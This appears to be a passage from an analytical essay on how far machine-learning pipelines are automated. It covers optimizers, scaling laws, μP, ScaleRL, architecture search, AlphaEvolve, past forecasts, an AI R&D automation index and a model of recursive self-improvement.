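| Optimizer | *DeepSeek-V4*, *Kimi K2*, *AliceAI-Foundation-80B* (Muon); *Olmo 3* (AdamW) | – | – |
| Learning rate | *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* | *Qwen3*, *AliceAI-Foundation-80B* | – |
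| Data mixture | *DeepSeek-V4*, *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* | *Qwen3*, *Olmo 3* | – |
| Reinforcement learning rule | *DeepSeek-V4*, *Qwen3* (GRPO); *Kimi K2* (its own rule) | – | – |

None of these developers reports using an optimizer or reinforcement learning rule that an outer loop found. Muon has replaced AdamW in several models, but people designed both. Ranganath still calls AdamW the reference optimizer for most language model training in 2026.

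Developers mostly revise their previous model. DeepSeek-AI changed the attention layers, the connections between layers and the optimizer, but kept DeepSeek-V3's settings for every detail it didn't specify. Its GRPO settings stayed close to those of its earlier work. NVIDIA built Nemotron 3 Nano by adding mixtures of experts to an older design, and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) extends the architecture of Nemotron 3 Super to 550 billion parameters. NVIDIA had trained the original model of Nemotron 3.5 Lightning with learning rates between 0.00001 and 0.001, and for Lightning it raised the rate from the bottom of that range to 0.0001.

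Some of the revisions were made to save memory. Attention needs more memory as a text gets longer, while a Mamba layer stores a fixed amount of information, so *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) recommends many Mamba layers and only a few attention layers. Other revisions addressed problems during training. DeepSeek-AI traced sudden jumps in loss to extreme values in the expert layers. It limited some of those values to between −10 and 10 and, when a jump occurred, had the router temporarily use slightly older parameters than the rest of the network. Both fixes worked, although the team has no full theory of why. A search on small models would miss such fixes if the problem appears only at large scale.

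At least one part of a current model came from a search. Nemotron 3 Nano's expert layers use squared ReLU, an activation function that Primer's search found. But DeepSeek-AI used a fixed formula to assign tokens to experts in the first three expert layers, and a learned router in all the others.

Data mixtures also depend on judgement. NVIDIA gave Indian languages 10% of one 100-billion-token training stage, after tests on the smaller Lightning model had shown diminishing gains from larger shares.

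### Settings fitted to small runs

To carry settings over from small models to a very large one, developers often use a scaling law. This is a formula, fitted to many small training runs, that predicts how the loss or the best setting changes with the size of the model and the amount of data or computation. DeepSeek-AI published two such formulas in *DeepSeek LLM* (2024):

learning rate = 0.3118 × C^(−0.125)

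batch size = 0.2920 × C^0.3271

Raising the number of arithmetic operations in the training run from 10²⁰ to 10²⁴ lowers the learning rate from about 0.00099 to 0.00031 and increases the batch size from 1 million to about 21 million tokens.

The developers of AliceAI-Foundation-80B fitted their own formulas for the best learning rate and batch size given a model's size and amount of training data. They used models of about 5 and 10 billion parameters, trained on 100 to 600 billion tokens. For each combination of size and data, they fitted a surface to the losses at different learning rates and batch sizes, then used its lowest point to fit the formulas.

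Such formulas can disagree. For a batch of 33 million tokens, *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* predicts a best learning rate of 0.00051. The formula for Laguna, another model trained with Muon, gives about 0.00032 after a rough conversion between the two learning-rate schedules. The prediction also depended strongly on the data used to measure the loss and on the mathematical form of the law, and people choose both.

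Small runs can also guide the design of a model or its data. Moonshot AI fitted a scaling law to decide how many experts to include. It found that a model using one expert in 48 needed about 40% less computation than a model using one in eight to reach the same loss. For the first training stage of Olmo 3, the Allen Institute trained many small models on different data mixtures, fitted a formula for how the mixture affects performance on each task, and chose the mixture with the best predicted results. *Olmix* (2026) develops this method into a general framework, including ways to reuse earlier small runs when the available data changes.

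### A rule for wider networks

The maximal update parametrization, or μP, gives a rule derived from theory instead of a fitted curve. Greg Yang, Edward Hu and colleagues (2022) describe it in *Tensor Programs V*. Adam's steps, like those of learned optimizers, become too large on wide networks. With a learning rate of α, one step moves the output of a unit in a layer of width n by an amount proportional to αn. To keep that amount constant, the learning rate for the hidden layers has to fall in inverse proportion to the width:

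α(n) = α(n₀) × n₀ / n

If a learning rate of 0.01 is best at a width of 256, the rule gives 0.01 × 256/8,192 ≈ 0.0003 at a width of 8,192. μP also sets the size of the starting weights and scales the output layer. Yang and colleagues used μP to transfer settings tuned on a 40-million-parameter model to a 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3. The resulting model outperformed the published version, and the tuning took 7% as much computation as training the large model.

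The argument covers width but doesn't automatically extend to depth, batch size or training length, and it depends on the optimizer. A Muon update has about the same size in every direction. DeepSeek-AI rescales it so that a typical entry is 0.18 before multiplying by the learning rate, which lets the company reuse learning rates meant for AdamW. With entries of fixed size, the effect of a Muon update on the output grows only with the square root of the width, so the learning rate should shrink by the same factor.

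DeepSeek-AI lists its learning rates without explaining how it chose them. The table compares the two learning rates in *DeepSeek-V4* with this rule and with the 2024 formula. The estimate of C is six times the number of active parameters times the number of tokens.

| Model | Width | Learning rate used | Square-root rule, starting from Flash | 2024 formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 4,096 | 0.00027 | – | 0.00028 |
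| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 7,168 | 0.00020 | 0.00020 | 0.00023 |

Both rules come close, even though the 2024 formula was fitted to much smaller models of a different design. DeepSeek-AI may have used either rule or neither, and two numbers are too few to tell. Technical reports often leave this unclear because they list settings without explaining how they were chosen.

Scaling laws and μP reduce trial and error, but they aren't learned pipelines. People still decide which settings to study, and both methods keep the hand-designed optimizer and adjust only one or two of its hyperparameters. They do, however, carry results from small models to models thousands of times larger, which most outer loops have failed to do.

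### What small runs cannot settle

SII and Xinxu AI (2026) argue in *No Second Run* that small training runs can't answer every question about a large one. They trained a 30-billion-parameter model on 11.8 trillion tokens in three months. The project involved 1,053 data subsets, more than 130 versions of the training software and 106 hyperparameter fields. Answering a question that involves several of these at once may require a test almost as large as the run itself.

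The team therefore used AI agents mainly to find faults. In two pilot runs, agents searched training records and traced odd measurements to their causes. For example, the load on the experts looked normal when averaged across all layers but was badly unbalanced in layers 15 and 18. With the agents' help, the team resolved five faults of this kind in about a month. At 1 trillion tokens, the average score on 22 tests rose from 47.78 in the first pilot to 51.96 in the second and 56.83 in the main run. The data and the settings changed together, so the agents' share of the gain is unknown.

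Unlike an outer loop, which scores thousands of candidates, the agents read evidence and suggested repairs, as an engineer would. This kind of automation may be more practical when a team can afford only one full run.

### ScaleRL

Reinforcement learning for language models had no established scaling laws until Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours looking for one. They measured the share of held-out mathematics problems that a model solved, R, after C GPU-hours of training, and fitted the curve

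R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the share solved at the start, and A is the ceiling the curve approaches. C_mid is the computation needed to reach half of the total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is.

Suppose two training recipes both start at 0.20 with B = 1. The first has a ceiling of 0.50 and reaches half its gain at 1,000 GPU-hours. The second has a ceiling of 0.60 but takes 4,000 GPU-hours to reach half its gain. The first leads by 0.44 to 0.40 after 4,000 GPU-hours but trails by 0.50 to 0.58 after 100,000. An outer loop that scored recipes after short runs would therefore pick the first, even though it does worse in long runs.

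Khatri and colleagues started from a version of GRPO and changed one part at a time on an 8-billion-parameter model. Their first runs took about 4,000 GPU-hours each, and they used longer runs when a change proved stable. They compared two ways of generating answers while training continues, three loss functions, three ways of averaging the loss, three ways of normalizing the advantage, and three other changes that could each be on or off. Testing all 432 combinations at 4,000 GPU-hours each would have taken 1.7 million GPU-hours, about four times as many as the whole study used.

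Some choices made a large difference, such as computing the network's last layer at higher numerical precision, which raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. The three ways of normalizing the advantage performed about equally well, so the researchers chose the one that seemed theoretically sound and did very slightly better. In general, they preferred the option with the higher ceiling, and compared efficiency when the ceilings were similar.

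The researchers called the combined recipe ScaleRL and then reversed each choice in turn, in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. Most of these versions reached about the same performance ceiling and differed mainly in how fast they approached it. Even reversing the precision fix now made little difference. They kept the fix because it helped with other loss functions and with a larger model, a judgement about robustness that they could not have made from a single score.

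The final run took 100,000 GPU-hours. A curve fitted to the first half predicted the second half closely. This is strong evidence that short runs can predict longer ones with the same recipe, at least on problems like those used in training. Predictions for a new model or a new kind of task would need to be tested separately.

One of the paper's three main principles refers to Sutton's bitter lesson, because methods that do well with little computation can fall behind with more. But people had proposed every option in the comparison, ScaleRL combines existing methods, and the four earlier recipes it beat were also hand-designed. The study therefore supports testing algorithms at scale more than letting a machine design them. It also suggests that future outer loops would do better to score algorithms by their predicted performance ceiling than by their current result, though each prediction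 would take thousands of GPU-hours.

### Searched architectures in released models

NVIDIA uses architecture search to make smaller versions of models it has already trained. Its Puzzle method first creates several alternatives for each layer, such as versions with fewer experts, and gives each alternative a quality score. It then chooses one alternative j for each layer l by solving

maximize Σ q(l, j) x(l, j), subject to Σ c(l, j) x(l, j) ≤ budget

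where q is the quality score, c is the memory or time that the alternative needs, and x is 1 for the chosen alternative and 0 for the others. With five alternatives for each of 40 layers, there are about 10²⁸ possible models, but only 200 alternatives to score. The method assumes that the effects of changing different layers roughly add up.

*Nemotron-Labs-3-Puzzle-75B-A9B* applies this to Nemotron 3 Super, which has 120 billion parameters and was trained on 25 trillion tokens (*Nemotron 3 Super*, 2026), and compresses it to 75 billion parameters. People limited the search to the expert layers. They shrank all the Mamba layers by the same amount because of limits in the software that runs the model, and left the attention layers unchanged because those layers already used little memory.

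In an earlier compression, described in *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025), NVIDIA narrowed the search by hand. Hundreds of candidates fitted its memory limit. It first compared three depths, and average accuracy was 44.9% with 52 layers, 47.4% with 54 and 51.5% with 56. It then fixed the depth at 56 layers and compared only widths. This saved a great deal of computation, but it could have missed a shallower model that would have done better with wider layers.

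Nemotron 3.5 Bolt comes closest to a learned architecture. NVIDIA made it by compressing Nemotron 3.5 Super from 120 billion parameters to 74 billion, using a small router network to choose which parts to keep. Gradient descent trained the router to make the compressed model imitate the original within a size limit, much as it adjusted the weights on candidate operations in DARTS.

Searches can also find patterns that designers rarely try, such as varying the number of experts from layer to layer. Nemotron 3.5 Super has 512 experts in every expert layer. In *AutoCompress* (2026), a search over smaller versions of the model selected one with between 240 and 496 experts in each expert layer. The search kept all 88 layers and their main width.

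These searches work partly because every candidate inherits trained weights rather than starting from scratch, which avoids most of the computation that made early architecture search impractical. Inheriting weights also limits the search to removing or resizing parts of a model that people designed. The results are good evidence that companies find search useful for fitting a model to particular hardware, but only weak evidence that search will produce the next original architecture.

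### AlphaEvolve at Google

The most measurable effects of search by a language model come from Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025). AlphaEvolve wrote a program that helps assign jobs to machines in Google's data centers. By 2025, the program had been in use for more than a year and had recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources. AlphaEvolve also removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit, and Google included the change in an upcoming TPU after checking that the circuit still gave correct results.

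AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide large matrix multiplications into smaller ones for Gemini, Google's main language model. This made one piece of code 23% faster and reduced Gemini's training time by 1%. If the code ran 1.23 times as fast, its running time fell by about 19%, so it must have taken up about 5% of training time, which is the most that any speedup of this code could have saved. Google DeepMind also reports that this kind of optimization now takes days of automated experiments instead of weeks of expert effort.

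A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a regular tool for designing TPUs. In two days it found better rules for what to keep in a chip's fast memory, a task that had taken people months. It also reduced by 20% the extra data that Google's Spanner database writes. Outside Google, the payments company Klarna used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest transformers and improve the model's quality. The update gives no new figure for Gemini's training time.

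These are the company's own figures, but several describe systems in daily use, which is better evidence than a benchmark score. Most of the results concern code that a program can check for correctness and quickly time. The faster matrix multiplication does the same calculation, so it made Gemini cheaper to train without changing its learning rule. The results therefore support automated engineering of the pipeline much more than automated discovery of how models should learn.

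### How researchers tune, and what reports leave out

Surveys cover researchers who never publish a technical report on a large model. Xavier Bouthillier and Gaël Varoquaux (2020) asked researchers with papers at NeurIPS 2019 and ICLR 2020 how they ran their experiments. Most of those who tuned hyperparameters did so by hand or with simple methods such as grid search, and few used anything more advanced. The survey predates coding agents that can run a search on request.

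A later interview study, *Why Do Machine Learning Practitioners Still Use Manual Tuning?* (2022) by Niklas Hasebrook and colleagues, suggests why manual tuning lasted. It identified six goals behind practitioners' choice of method. One was to understand the model better, which people do partly by changing settings and watching what happens. A better search algorithm wouldn't meet that goal, so practitioners may be slow to adopt automatic tuning even when it performs well.

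The largest gap in the evidence concerns closed laboratories. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish little about how they train their best models, and a company with a much better learned optimizer would have good reason to keep it secret. DeepSeek-AI estimated that its open model V4, trained with a hand-designed optimizer and GRPO, was about three to six months behind the best closed models in reasoning when it was released. Learned versions therefore aren't necessary to reach that level. But the gap could have many causes, so one can't infer from it what the closed laboratories use.

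Even open reports rarely list the methods that developers tried and rejected. If a report doesn't mention a learned optimizer, the developers may have tested one on a small model and dropped it, or they may never have considered it. Only the first case would be evidence against learned optimizers.

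## Forecasts: earlier predictions checked and current ones compared

Senior people at Google made hopeful forecasts about automated machine learning in 2017 and 2018. In talks in 2017, Jeff Dean, then head of the Google Brain research team, showed a slide that listed machine-learning expertise, data and computation as the requirements for a solution. He asked whether "data + 100X computation" might be enough instead. *Transcript of Jeff Dean at ScaledML 2018* (Hart, 2018) records him asking a year later whether his team could "get the human out of the loop" whenever a new machine-learning problem came up. Dean guessed that 10,000 organizations were using machine learning in real products, while 10 million had data suited to it.

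In May 2017, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, hoped that automated design would let "hundreds of thousands of developers" design new neural networks within three to five years, or by 2022 at the latest.

Expertise was still necessary even after the extra computation became available. Zoph and Le's search trained 12,800 networks to find one design, far more than 100, and people still had to design the search space. By 2022 a great many developers were using neural networks, but mostly by adapting ones that specialists had already trained. This brought Dean's practical aim, machine learning without an expert for each new problem, much closer in a way that neither forecast described. In his 2018 talk, Dean also cautioned that automated search needs a good measure of what people really care about, and that caveat has held up better than the forecast.

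Architecture search was the first technique Dean named for removing the expert, but people still design the architectures of large language models. In March 2026, Fortune (2026) reported on a loop by the researcher Andrej Karpathy in which an AI agent repeatedly edits the training code of a small language model. When critics said he had rediscovered automated machine learning, he replied that architecture search was not nearly as powerful as his loop. Quoc Le, who co-invented architecture search, told WIRED in 2026 that he was excited by the possibility of AI systems discovering new architectures, according to Soha's Vietnamese news report *Tiến sĩ người Việt Lê Viết Quốc cùng 3 “bộ não”*.

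Two more recent forecasts were more accurate. In 2025 Dean predicted that AI would reach the level of junior engineers within a year, according to Sequoia Capital's *LIVE*. That was roughly right for coding, though a junior engineer's job involves more than code. In October 2025 OpenAI set a goal of building an automated "research intern" by September 2026, and in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) it announced that it had succeeded. OpenAI defines the intern as a system that can do clearly specified research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and set priorities. But OpenAI set the goal and measured the result itself, and Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. OpenAI's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

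The forecasts about doing engineering work came true roughly on time, but those about replacing the designers of learning systems did not. There are so few forecasts that this is only weak evidence of a difference between the two kinds.

### What there is to extrapolate

A trend in the share of pipeline parts that are learned would mostly reflect how someone chose to divide the pipeline, because there is no agreed way to count the parts. If the parts are features, architecture, augmentation, hyperparameters, optimizer and update rule, and only the features are learned, the share is one in six. If detectors for edges, textures and shapes count as separate parts, the share for the same pipeline is three in eight. New parts also keep appearing, such as the router in a mixture of experts, and augmentation went from a learned policy back to a hand-written rule.

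A better series tracks how well discovered rules perform as the number of training tasks grows, because researchers can measure this on held-out tasks. But it has few points. The Learned Policy Gradient curve stops at 15 toy environments and the DiscoRL curve stops at 57 games, and we can't combine them into one curve because the tests were different.

The third candidate is the share of AI research that AI does. The most detailed figures come from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026. Its R&D Automation Index runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, full autonomy. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that at AL4 the AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. By August 2026, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development,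 up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 (collaboration) or above, and none was at AL5. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* gives the starting point as 1% in March, which would make the rise slightly steeper.

*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes how Anthropic built the index. The company drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July 2026 internal records and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff did these tasks and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model assigned the automation levels. A Claude model may overrate Claude's contribution, though a constant bias would distort the index's rise less than its level.

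A share like this can rise quickly even if AI improves at a steady pace. Suppose AI's contribution to different tasks follows a bell curve, and a task counts as AI-led once it passes a fixed threshold. Going from 1% to 26% takes a shift of 1.7 standard deviations, and another shift of that size over the next six months would bring the share to 85%. A straight line through the two points gives 51% for the same date, while another 26-fold increase would give an impossible 676%. Two points aren't enough to determine whether 51% or 85% is the better guess.

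### More productive staff, but not twice the progress

The index measures who does the work, and a company could automate much of its work without getting results much faster. Anthropic's staff reported that Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, made them about four times as productive. Yet Anthropic did not find that its overall progress had doubled, and estimated that a doubling would take an uplift "roughly an order of magnitude larger than what we observe". Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this estimate. Redwood also doubts the fourfold figure, and guesses that speeding up people's work about fivefold would be enough to double progress.

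A simple model helps to compare these estimates. Suppose AI speeds up a share p of the time a research project takes by a factor s, and the rest is spent waiting for experiments. The whole project then becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If doubling progress takes a fortyfold speedup, p is 51%. If it takes a fivefold speedup, p is 63%. A fairly small disagreement about waiting time therefore produces a large disagreement about the speedup needed. With a real fourfold speedup, projects would run 1.6 times as fast in the first case and 1.9 times as fast in the second. The model is crude, because researchers with much faster assistants could also choose better experiments and run fewer of them.

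### Agents on open-ended questions

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the work of building a leading model into engineering and research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could do both. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to the NeurIPS conference. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 got six days, $3,000 of model use, additional credit for graphics processors, and web access to write a paper. The original authors then reviewed the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

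The agents did all the engineering without help, but both papers were clear rejections, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed directions much like the human researchers', then dismissed them after tests on small or artificial datasets. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. When AI reviewers criticized the research design, the agents added caveats instead of changing it. Each finished with more than half of its model budget unspent. Repeating one question with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software gave similar results.

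Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew an AI had written what they were grading. Stronger models have also come out since. But the distinction between engineering and research matters for outer loops. Searching for an update rule gives every candidate a score, which makes it closer to the tasks on which Kirgis and colleagues say agents already beat human baselines, such as speeding up the training of a small language model. Deciding which search to build, and noticing that it has reached a dead end, requires the kind of judgement the agents lacked.

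### Whether the loop can sustain itself

Better AI could speed up research into algorithms, which would in turn produce better AI. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when this process would keep accelerating without more researchers or more computation. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

return to research × effect of AI on research × effect of algorithms on AI > 1

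The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little computation a given level of capability takes, divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that both grow about threefold a year, so the return is 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and set the effect of algorithms on AI at 6.5. The condition therefore holds if each extra point on the index makes research at least 1/6.5, or about 15%, more productive. They roughly estimate that the actual figure has been 9% since coding agents appeared.

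The product is then 1 × 0.09 × 6.5 ≈ 0.59. Each gain leads to another gain 0.59 times as large, so the total approaches 1/(1 − 0.59) ≈ 2.4 times the first gain. The loop amplifies improvements from elsewhere but can't keep going by itself. Cunningham and colleagues add that the 9% figure has been rising, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

Their conclusion is sensitive to the estimate of algorithmic progress. They used an estimate for pre-training, but also list two for the whole process of building a model. The table shows the result with each of the three, keeping everything else the same.

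| Yearly gain in efficiency | Return to research | Threshold per index point | Product at 9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.0 | 15% | 0.59 |
| 3.5 times | 1.1 | 13% | 0.67 |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 7% | 1.2 |

With the highest estimate, the loop would already be self-sustaining, but other missing data could weaken that conclusion. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computation spent on internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If this means total research effort is growing faster than threefold a year, the return to research is lower and the threshold is higher. The model is useful for deciding what to measure, but the available data are not enough to determine whether the loop is self-sustaining.

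Cunningham and colleagues also explain why an acceleration might be short. AI will help most where results are easy to check, such as making existing code run faster, and less where checking takes a lot of computation, such as designing architectures. Code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training, and AI makes one of them ten times cheaper. The total cost falls to 55% of the original, and further improvements to that process can't bring it below 50%.

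### Discovery Loop

Dean and Le are now testing their old forecast at Discovery Loop, a company they founded in August 2026 with two other Google veterans, Sanjay Ghemawat and Oriol Vinyals. They founded it to automate experiments, starting with machine-learning research. The company expects its approach to work for "any learning loop with measurable outcomes", a condition similar to Dean's 2018 caveat.

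In December, Dean (2026) announced in *Our Seed Round* that the company had raised $1.2 billion and run more than 5,000 automated improvement loops on its models and infrastructure. He also wrote that its staff were "at least 10x as productive per person" as what they had seen elsewhere. He gave no benchmark results and didn't say how he measured productivity or how many of the loops had improved anything. A loop could be a minor change to a scheduling program or a new way to train a model. In under four months, 5,000 loops is about 42 a day, or roughly one per person at a company of 43. Zoph and Le's search alone evaluated more than twice as many candidates. Evidence would be a method from these loops that beats Muon or GRPO when people outside the company test it.

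### The case for extrapolating

David Silver and Richard Sutton make the broadest forecast in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They argue that systems trained on human data are nearing the limits of what that data can teach, especially in mathematics, coding and science, and that further progress will come from agents that learn from the results of their own actions. Unlike the supply of human text, the supply of such experience can grow with computation. Their example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that started from about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated 100 million more.

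Their argument is about what agents learn from, and agents could learn from experience using a hand-designed rule such as GRPO. The DiscoRL paper, which Silver also co-wrote, extends the forecast to learned rules, concluding that the algorithms needed for advanced AI "may soon be automatically discovered from the experiences of agents". If experience becomes plentiful and varied, an outer loop will have more of the training tasks that improved DiscoRL's results. Clune's historical trend is then a reason to expect learned rules to replace hand-designed ones, as happened with image features. Neither the DiscoRL paper nor Clune gives a date, so their forecasts are hard to score.

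### Trials, proxies and objectives

Most outer loops need a training run for every trial. Sutton's usual answer is that computation keeps getting cheaper. This answer holds for tasks of a fixed size, such as an Atari game, but not for the largest models, because their training runs grow too. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that training computation for leading models has grown by a factor of four to five each year, while the total supply of chips grows by a factor of about 3.3. If both rates continued, the total supply could complete about a quarter fewer full-size runs each year.

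The better reply is that a search doesn't need full-size runs. DiscoRL's took only about three agent lifetimes per game. Other searches test candidates on small models. Testing 100 candidates at 1% of the cost of a full run each costs

100 × 0.01 = 1 full run

instead of 100. The saving is real only if the ranking of the candidates carries over to full size. Suppose the candidates would change the cost of a full run by 0% on average, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The best of 100 saves about 5%. The next table shows what happens when a search picks the winner from the small runs instead, depending on how closely small-scale and full-scale results are correlated.

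| Correlation | Expected saving per full run | Full runs needed to recover the search |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 5.0% | 20 |
| 0.5 | 2.5% | 40 |
| 0.2 | 1.0% | 100 |
| 0 | None | Never |

Few developers train 40 models of the largest size with one recipe, so at that size even a search with a fairly good proxy may not save more than it uses. A candidate that saves 30% would change this, but such candidates are much rarer than the middle of the bell curve might suggest, and small runs may miss them. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithmic progress in pre-training has been about 1.5 times a year at small scale and 2.5 times at the largest, which compounds over four years to 5 times and 39 times. Many of the most valuable improvements would therefore have looked modest in a small test.

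Supporters can reply that human researchers face the same problem, since they also try ideas on small models first. A search can retest leading candidates at increasing sizes, as Peng and colleagues did, or predict each candidate's performance ceiling, as in ScaleRL. Both methods reduce the risk of choosing a candidate that works only at small scale. Neither can recover a good idea rejected in the first round unless the search deliberately keeps some weaker candidates.

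Even if trials took very little time or compute, people would still choose the tasks and decide what counts as success. Programs can now generate some tasks, including GREMLIN's random environments, but someone has to check that a rule learned on them works on tasks people care about. Silver and Sutton suggest basing rewards on measurements of the world, such as heart rate for a health assistant or exam results for a tutor. A person would state a broad goal, a neural network would select and combine the relevant measurements, and the person's feedback would correct that choice over time. This needs much less human work than writing a reward function for every task, but it relies on people noticing when the measurements fail to reflect the goal, as they did with AdaEvolve's incomplete schedule.
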